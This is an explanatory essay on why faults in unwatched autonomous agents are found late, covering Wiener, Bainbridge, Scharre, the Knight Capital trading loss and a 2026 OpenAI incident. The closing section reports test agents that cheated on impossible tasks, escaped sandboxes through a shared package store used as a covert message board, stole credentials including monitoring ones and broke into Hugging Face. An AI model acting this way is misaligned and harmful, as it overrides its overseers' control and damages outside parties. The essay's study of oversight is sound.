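# Autonomous agents out of their makers' sight: late discovery of faults and the limits of manual intervention

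## Why faults are found late when nobody is watching

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person ordering each one. Examples include a program that trades shares, a driverless taxi, a spacecraft that plans its own manoeuvres and a language model that works through a long task on a computer. An agent's maker designs it and its operator runs it, though often one company does both. Neither watches every action. People hand work to agents largely because they do not want to watch it or cannot, since it happens in milliseconds, under ice or millions of kilometres away. When such an agent goes wrong, minutes or months can pass before anyone notices, and whoever notices may be unable to stop it in time. Mathematicians, engineers and psychologists wrote about this problem long before the present generation of AI systems, and much of their work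 still applies.

Computer scientists now often use "agent" in a narrower sense. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An agent in this sense works out its course of action while it runs, from its goal, observations and memory, whereas an ordinary program follows code that someone fixed beforehand. This excludes a conventional trading program, which executes strategies that analysts wrote, and a spacecraft that follows a mission plan with prepared branches. The wider definition suits the study of late discovery better, because a fixed program can run unwatched for just as long as an improvising one. Foster's distinction still matters for detecting faults, because an observer can compare a fixed program's behaviour with its specification, but nobody has a list of correct actions for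 an agent that decides what to do as it runs.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech treats as synonyms. The distinction is useful because years can pass between a fault, the error it causes and the resulting failure. A failure is the event in which a system stops delivering correct service, which a user could observe. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, and it is dormant until it becomes active by producing one.

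A car-park ticket machine whose program gives every February 28 days has a fault from the day it is installed, but it can work correctly for years. At midnight at the start of 29 February, the fault becomes active and causes an error in the machine's memory, which now holds the date 1 March. Nobody can see the error, because nobody is buying a ticket. Avižienis and colleagues call an undetected error "latent". The failure comes at seven in the morning, when the machine prints a ticket with the wrong date. Even then, the first driver may put the ticket on the dashboard without reading it.

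A system can also fail while following its specification exactly. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for, which covers an agent that faithfully pursues a badly worded goal. Failures can also spread between components. If component A delivers something wrong to component B, A's failure is a fault for B and can produce a new error there. An operator who then sees B misbehave is seeing a late effect of a problem that began in A or earlier.

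### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described the timing problem when there were few machines it applied to. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that people can interfere with a machine at any time because people made it. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they make. But he argued that a machine that works much faster than a person can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism then comes too late to matter.

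Wiener argued that to steer a machine away from disaster, a person must be able to change its course and know when to do so. He compared the lack of this knowledge to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound but the patient cannot stand because the body sends no signals about its own position. The owners of a fast machine may likewise have a working switch but not know when to use it until it is too late.

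Wiener cited a checkers program at IBM as evidence that machines could already surpass their designers. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it, Arthur Samuel. Samuel replied in *Science* that September: "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Apart from an infrequent malfunction, he held, a machine puts out only what someone has put in. He seems to have kept this view, since in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981) he praised an earlier paper of Wiener's as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article.

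Samuel's argument addresses who is answerable for a machine's aims much more than whether anyone can stop the machine. In Wiener's own example, the sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns, even though the broom, like Samuel's machine, has no will and does only what it was told to do. Samuel's phrase about rules that the programmer specified also fits today's neural networks poorly, since their makers train them on data and cannot read the resulting rules off the network. His exception for infrequent malfunctions covers many malfunctions once a system runs often enough.

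### Three delays and what they cost

A failure's duration has three parts. The detection delay lasts from the first unwanted act until a sign of it first reaches a responsible person. The recognition delay lasts from that sign until someone correctly understands what is happening. The stopping delay lasts from that understanding until the unwanted acts end. The duration does not include time when the fault is dormant, such as the years when the ticket machine's faulty calendar did no harm.

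Wiener's illustrations fall on different parts of this scale. He imagined a bottle factory whose program maximises output, and whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have halted production. The whole loss comes from late detection, because the owner gets no sign of the problem even though nothing happens quickly. The apprentice can see the water and knows where it is coming from, but he would drown if he had to search his master's books for the counter-spell. The learning machine illustrates the recognition delay, since its designer watches its moves but no longer understands their purpose.

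If a failing agent does harm at a steady rate, the total is simple:

harm = rate of harm × (detection delay + recognition delay + stopping delay)

Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent misreads a price list and wastes $200 a minute. After 90 minutes, a supplier calls about an odd order. Staff spend 45 minutes believing the supplier made the mistake, then another 15 finding someone with the authority to switch the agent off. By then the failure has run for 150 minutes and cost $30,000. Halving the 90-minute detection delay would have saved $9,000, compared with $3,000 for an emergency button that worked instantly.

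The model leaves out several factors. The rate of harm can change, and a person who has misunderstood the problem may raise it by intervening. Only some acts can be undone. Stopping an agent can itself cause harm if it is flying an aircraft. But the model still shows that a fast way to stop an agent prevents little harm if nobody knows for an hour and a half that it needs stopping.

Some failures spread, for instance when one agent passes a bad instruction to others or an intruder uses each computer to reach the next. If the number affected doubles at a fixed interval, then

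number affected = number at the start × 2^(total delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the purchasing agent's error spreads to other purchasing agents, the number of faulty agents doubles every 30 minutes, and the delays stay the same. After 150 minutes, or five doublings, one faulty agent has become 32. If each wastes $200 a minute once it is faulty, and the growth is smooth, the total loss is $200 × (30 ÷ ln 2) × (2⁵ − 1), or about $268,000. More than half of that falls in the last 30 minutes. The instant button, which saved a tenth of the loss in the steady case, now saves about 30%, as would any other measure that cut the total delay by 15 minutes. The growth ends when every agent the error can reach is faulty, so the formula describes the early part of an outbreak and overstates the losses after that.

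### Damage before correction

Scharre (2016) bases an argument about weapons on the same quantity in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security. He calls it "damage potential", meaning the amount of damage a failing system could do before a human operator could correct it. For a weapon, this depends on what it carries, where it operates, how quickly it attacks one target after another, how far it can travel, and how much time passes between the failure and the correction.

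How long a fault goes uncorrected depends largely on the kind of human control. A semi-autonomous system does one task and waits for approval before the next, so a person who sees a weapon's first attack go wrong can refuse the second. A supervised system carries on unless someone intervenes, and the intervention is delayed by the time the signal takes to travel and the supervisor takes to understand it. A fully autonomous system gives nobody the chance to observe and correct it in time. Scharre's example is a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner learns only on coming home whether it worked properly. A system can be called supervised even when the supervisor has little real control. In a self-driving car at highway speed, in dense traffic, with an inattentive person behind the wheel, the steering wheel offers "merely the illusion of control".

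For weapons, the harm model must also include the ammunition supply and the number of copies. In the most extreme case, an autonomous weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, so the size of its magazine limits the harm even if the delays never end. A software flaw in one weapon is also likely to be present in every other weapon of the same type, and if the same conditions trigger it everywhere, the harm involves the whole fleet from the start. Scharre therefore wants militaries to add up the potential damage from all weapons of one type operating at the same time.

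Scharre shows that one failure of an autonomous weapon can do more damage than one failure of an otherwise similar weapon that waits for approval. The autonomous weapon might still do less harm overall if it failed far less often than a human-controlled one. Scharre accepts that people make terrible mistakes in war too, and he defines risk to include the probability of failure as well as its consequences. Comparing the overall risk of the two weapons therefore requires knowing how often each kind fails. Scharre doubts that anyone can know this with confidence for a complex system, because nobody can check its behaviour under all the conditions it may meet.

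### What testing leaves behind

Even extensive testing can miss a rare fault. Suppose an agent fails, on average, once in 10,000 runs, and its maker tests it 10,000 times. Each run has a 0.9999 chance of going well, so the chance that the maker sees no failures is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. If the agent then goes into service and does a million runs a day, the same fault will cause about 100 failures a day. If the runs are evenly spaced, the first failure can be expected after about a quarter of an hour.

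If an agent fails in 1 of every 10,000 runs, its maker needs about 30,000 test runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the maker can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which at a million runs a day still permits 300 failures daily. At that volume, a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 happens about 100 times a day without raising an alert. An operator who reads a random 1% of runs will see it about once a day on average, and must then recognise it as a failure.

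All of this assumes that test runs resemble real ones, which makes testing look more effective than it is. Scharre recounts how eight F-22 fighter jets, on their first deployment to the Pacific, lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. The date line was well known, but the tests had never run the software across it, and more flights on one side would not have revealed the fault.

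The faults that survive testing are hard to find afterwards because testers remove the ones they can reproduce. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults that remain in large and complex software are "elusive", meaning that they become active only under rare and complicated combinations of the system's internal state and the requests it receives. An engineer who receives a report of such a failure may repeat the request and see nothing wrong, which also lengthens the recognition delay.

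Makers can reduce the number of faults, but it takes a lot of work. Scharre gives an industry average of 15 to 50 faults per 1,000 lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 in some cases after rigorous internal testing. At the lowest rate, the more than 20 million lines in the F-35 fighter would still contain about 2,000 faults. NASA did eliminate faults from the space shuttle's software, but that software had only about 500,000 lines, and teams of engineers went through them.

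### Why people watch badly

If some faults are bound to reach service, the natural remedy is to have a person watch for them. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, tested how well people do this in the 1940s, when the pressing concern was radar operators, who stared at screens for hours. His volunteers spent two hours watching a blank clock face on which a pointer moved one step each second. Twelve times in every half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double step, and the volunteer had to press a key. The volunteers missed about one in six double steps in the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

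*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) draws on Mackworth's work to argue that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That is stronger than Mackworth's clock results support, since the volunteers still caught nearly three signals in four. But Mackworth's signal came once in 150 steps, and a failure that comes once in 10,000 runs is almost seventy times rarer. The person watching for it also may not know what it will look like.

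Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who studied the operators of chemical plants and similar processes. Her paper is mostly about what happens to skilled people when their job changes from doing the work to watching a machine do it, and the problems she describes affect all three delays. Operators detect faults late partly because they are bored, but also because an automatic controller compensates for a developing problem, which hides the trend until the problem is beyond control. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Alarms help, but someone has to notice when the alarm system itself has stopped working. Managers can make operators write down readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

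Operators who have not been running a process are worse at recognizing faults because they do not know what state it is in. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must step in at once decides on minimal information. Bainbridge also called it an impossible task to monitor the computer controlling the process. The owners installed it because it weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, so no person can check in real time that it is deciding correctly. A supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear how far the supervisor's assessment can be trusted.

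Operators become less able to stop a faulty process because manual skill fades without use. A formerly expert operator who takes over after months of watching may overcorrect and make the process oscillate, and then cannot tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or he is out of practice. He is also taking over after something has already gone wrong, when controlling the process takes more skill than usual.

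Researchers now call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who supervise automation lose both their skills and their awareness of the situation, and when the automation fails they perform worse than if they had been doing the work themselves. The crash of Air France Flight 447 on 1 June 2009 shows that detecting a fault early may not be enough. The airspeed sensors froze four hours out of Rio de Janeiro, and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. According to Scharre, they correctly identified the loss of airspeed readings within 11 seconds. The aircraft was flying normally, at a proper speed and altitude. The pilots then misread what it was doing and never reached a correct understanding. They made a series of errors that put the aircraft into a stall, and it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Scharre blames poor interfaces and opaque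 automation for part of the confusion.

Bainbridge recommended that operators get more practice, either by spending time at the controls in every shift or, failing that, by using a simulator. This led her to suggest that the final irony might be that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Practice has limits, since no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of.

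Bainbridge also proposed matching the response to the speed of the failure. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. This is a safe default, the action an agent is designed to take when it loses contact or its own checks fail. Where the process can run unattended for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs to build. Bainbridge concluded that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

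## Knight Capital's trading program, 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a stockbroking firm in Jersey City, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because one of its programs kept sending orders that no customer had placed. By Bainbridge's reasoning, a process that can fail this fast needs an automatic response, but Knight relied on people watching a screen. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

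The program was an order router called SMARS. US shares trade on several exchanges and other venues at once, and one venue might not have enough shares on offer to fill a large order. A router therefore splits a customer's order, known as the parent, into smaller child orders for different venues. To fill an order for 1,000 shares, it might try to buy 400 in one place and 600 in another. It has to count completed trades so that it stops at 1,000. SMARS did this at high speed without anyone approving each order, so it was an agent in the broad sense, though it followed fixed rules and learned nothing. It accounted for about 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares.

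### How old code came back

SMARS still contained the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. While in use, Power Peg counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was full. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders even when the parent was full, but the fault had no effect for seven years because nothing called the code.

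The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned to start the Retail Liquidity Program, a new scheme for small investors' orders, on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new router code for the scheme, meant to replace Power Peg, and reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" sent the order to the new function if the server had the new code, but still started Power Peg if the server had the old code. To be safe, every server needed the new code before the first flagged order arrived.

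Knight began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody did. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the event. Deleting Power Peg in 2003 or choosing a new flag could probably have averted it too.

### Ninety-seven emails

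The first sign came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system at Knight began sending automatic emails to a group of staff in response to customers' pre-market orders that were eligible for the new scheme. The emails referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30.

Nobody acted on the emails before the market opened or used them to diagnose the problem afterward. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. The SEC calls the emails a "potential opportunity" to fix the fault in time, which seems about right. To recognize the fault, a reader would have had to know that Knight had abandoned the Power Peg function nine years earlier and that no server should still have been running it. The word "disabled" might even have sounded reassuring. But an engineer who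 remembered Power Peg would have had the names of the fault and the router more than an hour before the market opened.

The emails also make the detection delay harder to measure. They reached responsible people's inboxes before the runaway trading began, so the delay is negative if detection is dated to their arrival, even though an unread message does not alert anyone to a fault.

### Forty-five minutes of trading

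When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it did not pass this to SMARS.

Power Peg processed 212 parent orders. From these the router produced 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades for each customer order and nearly 1,500 a second. In its press release, the SEC (2013) put the number of orders at more than 4 million, but its formal order gives that figure for executions and refers only to "millions" of orders. By the end, Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares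 it did not own and would have to buy them back.

Knight's first estimate of the loss, in a statement carried in The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012), was about $440 million before tax. By October, as Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, reported, the firm put it at $461.1 million. With the SEC's rounded figure, the average is

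$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

or about $170,000 a second. The real rate was not steady. A newspaper analysis of NYSE trading, reported by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, found volume 12% above the recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. It peaked at 9:58, at six times the usual level, and was nearly back to normal by 10:15.

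The average also does not show how the loss came about. Knight lost money on the positions it had built up, and the amount depended on the prices at which it could close them. Its own orders had moved those prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading. A firm that drives a price up by buying and then has to sell can expect to lose roughly what it added to the price. The loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion of combined positions, which is consistent with this.

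According to the SEC, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up at the opening. Duncan Niederauer, the NYSE's chief executive, said that the exchange contacted Knight within minutes, and a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) puts the call at about 9:35. People therefore took perhaps five minutes to notice the trading and another 40 to recognize the problem and stop it. At the average rate, those 40 minutes cost about $409 million, and probably more, since the trading started slowly.

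It is less clear how much of the 40 minutes was spent recognizing the problem and how much stopping it. Two unnamed people cited in Gulf News' *Knight Group trading loss linked to old software* said staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause. The Journal's sources said the NYSE called several times before "deciding to shut the firm off", but the SEC's order says only that Knight stopped sending orders. If the Journal's sources were right, the trading may have ended before anyone at Knight understood it.

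### The repair that spread the fault

Knight's technology staff tried to find and fix the problem while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. More parent orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Uninstalling the new code was a natural response, since trading had gone wrong on the first morning of its use and undoing the latest change is a standard first step after a software failure. But the new code was sound, and the trouble came from the one server that lacked it. Once Knight removed it from the other seven, all eight servers treated the flag on customers' orders as an instruction to start Power Peg. If flagged orders were spread evenly across the servers, the share going wrong would have risen from one in eight to all of them. This may explain the peak at 9:58, but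 the SEC does not give the time of the uninstallation.

In the harm model, this intervention increased the rate of harm during the recognition delay. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the unwanted orders whichever server or code was responsible, while a repair could work only if the diagnosis was right. Disconnection also makes customers' orders wait or go elsewhere, so staff who expect to find the bug in another minute may reasonably hesitate, but at $10 million a minute Knight could not afford to wait long. It had no procedure telling its technicians when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Other traders could not understand the delay. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm until the year before, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a minute or two would have surprised him.

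### The limits that were missing

Knight had controls on orders before they reached its router, SMARS, but few on orders leaving it. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, and had no procedure to halt the router when it behaved abnormally. One control kept order prices within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, which included all 212 orders.

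The unwanted shares piled up in the 33 Account, which held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account's $2 million limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted shares were coming from. Their main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. In heavy trading, it also fell behind and gave inaccurate reports.

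Suppose Knight had blocked all further orders from SMARS once unexplained positions reached $100 million. At the average rate of about $148 million a minute, the block would have come after 41 seconds, or somewhat later given the slow start. A 7% loss on those positions would have limited the damage to roughly $7 million, without anyone needing to know what Power Peg was. Choosing the limit is difficult, because a firm that handled about a tenth of US share trading could have legitimate positions that looked alarming, and people are tempted to raise or turn off a limit that often stops good business.

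Knight already had such a limit for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, where trading shut down automatically when losses passed a set level. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using data from a weekend disaster-recovery test to generate prices on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

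### The market access rule

The law already required automatic limits. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, after a series of trading errors and amid concern about brokers who let customers trade through them with no checks. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the SEC document that explains the rule, described a hypothetical failure much like the one Knight's router had 21 months later. In the example, an algorithm malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

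The rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject certain orders before they reach the market. These are orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look erroneous because of their price or size or because they seem to be duplicates. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

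Knight had assessed itself against the rule and concluded that it complied. In the assessment, it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate that said only that Knight had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error he did not notice.

The SEC found that Knight had violated the market access rule from July 2011 onwards because its limits, code deployment, incident procedures and reviews were inadequate. It also found breaches of the short-selling rules, since the router had sold short without marking the orders properly or arranging to borrow the shares. The SEC censured Knight, fined it $12 million and made it hire an independent consultant, in the first enforcement action under the market access rule. The fine was under 3% of the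 trading loss, which had already ended the firm's independence. Financial Advisor's *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software* reported that a $400 million rescue gave most of the company to a group of investors. *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares* (Flanagan, 2012) reported that by December 2012 exchanges had responded by starting to install their own safety systems, after an SEC roundtable in October had favoured kill switches.

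### Which lessons reach other agents

Knight's router fits Samuel's side of the argument with Wiener almost perfectly. It had no goals and did only what programmers had told it to do, some of them years earlier. Wiener's worry about timing still came true, because the router sent orders quickly and nothing was in place to stop them automatically.

The lessons that depend only on those two conditions apply to any fast agent, including one that learns. A cap on total exposure works without anyone knowing why the agent is exceeding it, provided someone can count what the agent uses up, as Knight could count dollars and shares. A rule to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards also works without that knowledge, where disconnecting is safe.

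Other lessons depend on SMARS being a fixed program with a known correct output. A parent order for 1,000 shares should never lead to the purchase of 2,000, so it is easy to write a check that compares outgoing orders with incoming ones. The SEC's investigators could trace the failure to a counting step that Knight had moved in 2005, because people can read a conventional program line by line. SMARS also did nothing to get around its operators. It kept sending orders until they stopped it, and the emails that morning had correctly named the faulty function.

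## OpenAI's test agents and the break-in at Hugging Face, 2026

In the early summer of 2026, OpenAI staff investigated warnings about their agents, whereas nobody at Knight had acted on the emails that named its faulty function. On one occasion the OpenAI staff correctly worked out much of what the agents were doing and let them continue. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, the isolated computer environments meant to limit what they could reach, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, a week after the break-in had ended and four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

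The fullest account is the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI made and operated the agents and wrote the report itself, whereas a regulator wrote the record of Knight's failure.

### A hacking test with the filters off

OpenAI had set the agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a piece of software with a known weakness and must turn the weakness into a working attack. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model to find out what an attacker could do with it and what protection it needs.

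OpenAI's public products use classifiers, which automatically block dangerous hacking work. The company left them off for ExploitGym because a model that kept being blocked would score below its real ability. It relied on sandboxes for protection instead. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, with no direct connection to the internet. But agents often need standard software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from Artifactory, a package store it ran on its own network. The agents shared Artifactory, which could reach the internet.

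Most of the agents in the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI sells a version of that model. Persistence mattered because many of the tasks may be impossible, and agents that made no progress by honest means looked for ways to cheat. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

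OpenAI also ran these evaluations without its monitors, automated systems that read an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) and flag signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account from the same day as the technical report, the monitors already covered many of the company's main training runs and most of its internal coding work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had put them where it thought the risk was highest. Sandboxed tests presumably looked safer, and would have been if the sandbox had held. The case for switching off filters was that they change what a test measures, but that did not apply to monitors, which only read and report and so would not have affected any scores.

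### From the first note to the last shutdown

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, except for when Hugging Face cut the agents off, which the outside investigators supplied. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file | No recorded response |
| About 26 May | Some reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
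| 26–27 June | Some gained administrator access to Artifactory | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Their heavy traffic knocked Artifactory out | A second alert; staff took Artifactory offline and began to rebuild it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | They regained internet access and set up a new message board | No recorded response |
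| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | They took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | A third alert at 12:03; staff began stopping runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives |

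The trouble began with broken tasks in training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a file it could not reach left a note in Artifactory, a store of software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory came to serve as a message board. About two weeks later, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and other agents on the internet without permission. OpenAI has not disclosed which team this was, how it interpreted what it saw, or whom it told.

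The alert of 27 June was for unusual scanning of the research network. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. Two weeks before the break-in, they had found both the channel the agents would use to organise it and the weak point in the sandbox. On-call staff nonetheless advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. One possible reason is that hacking looks normal in a hacking test. Scanning a network is clearly out of bounds during a spreadsheet task, but in ExploitGym it can look like thorough work. Bainbridge made a similar complaint about automation that does not "fail obviously".

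The run went on for another week, until the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory. This time the responders found an unauthorised administrator account and treated the matter as a security breach. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the security hole and reported it to Artifactory's developer, JFrog. Rebuilding Artifactory incidentally wiped the message board. The leaders who handled the incident did not know the board existed, even though on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May.

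OpenAI's engineers had repaired the software but left the agents unchanged. The company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at six minutes past midnight on 8 July. By that afternoon they had a new message board, built by a different method. The research model had gone through part of its training while the first board was in use, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. Wiping the board could not undo the effects of that training. Unlike Knight's engineers, who had made things worse with a wrong diagnosis, OpenAI's engineers had correctly diagnosed one flaw but mistaken it for the whole problem.

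On 16 July, Hugging Face published an account of the attack that blamed an "autonomous AI agent system", according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, asking whether the attackers had taken any of OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 on 19 July, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about odd behaviour by accounts associated with Artifactory. This alert finally led staff to act, and they began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. They also took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. At 17:34, an agent solved a task in the way the test intended.

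Even then, OpenAI did not know that it was looking at the Hugging Face attack. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and warned the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response and had found an OpenAI address in its investigation, which confirmed that this was the same attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*.

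Stopping everything took longer. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. But on 29 July it shut down another, little-used version from the same family that it had missed. A company cannot switch off a model without a complete list of where it is running, and OpenAI is now building a tool that finds and halts test runs by type of work, agent or task. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reported that on 23 July two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to have technical means of throttling their systems.

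### Eight weeks to understand

The lengths of the three delays depend on which act starts the clock.

| Clock starts with | Detection delay | Recognition delay | Stopping delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First note between agents, 12 May | 14 days, to about 26 May | 55 days, to 20 July | Up to 9 days, to 29 July |
| Administrator access to Artifactory, 26 June | Under 28 hours, to 27 June | 23 days, to 20 July | Up to 9 days, to 29 July |
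| Entry into Hugging Face, 11 July | 8 days, to 19 July | About 1 day, to 20 July | None, since Hugging Face had cut access on 13 July |

Recognition took 55 of the episode's 78 days, or about 70%. The share is about the same if the count starts in June, when the agents gained administrator access, because the alert came within about a day and the correct understanding more than three weeks later. Stopping took at most nine days, because OpenAI was already halting test runs on 19 July and the version it found on 29 July may have been doing nothing wrong.

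The answer is different for the Hugging Face break-in alone. Counting from 11 July, OpenAI's own systems took eight days to raise an alert about anything connected with it, and by then there was nothing at Hugging Face left to stop. But that count leaves out the three earlier occasions when OpenAI's staff could have prevented the break-in. The team that saw forbidden internet access in late May was not responsible for security, but ignoring what it saw seems too generous to OpenAI, because the team worked for the company that had forbidden the access. Counting 27 June as the first real sign instead would make detection 46 days and recognition 23.

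A faster alarm would have saved little time in June, because no one at OpenAI both knew of all three sightings and had a reason to see them as one problem. OpenAI concedes in its shorter account that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company "missed and failed to act on" several of them.

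The delay also looked longer to outsiders as OpenAI disclosed more. The Decoder, using an early Reuters timeline, reported that at least a week had passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's understanding of them. In early August, OpenAI researchers revealed that the agents had broken into the company's own testing infrastructure weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The technical report then disclosed the June advice not to stop the run and dated the first sighting to May.

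### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best picture of the episode's scale. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Roughly 1,200 of them found the July message board, and between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face.

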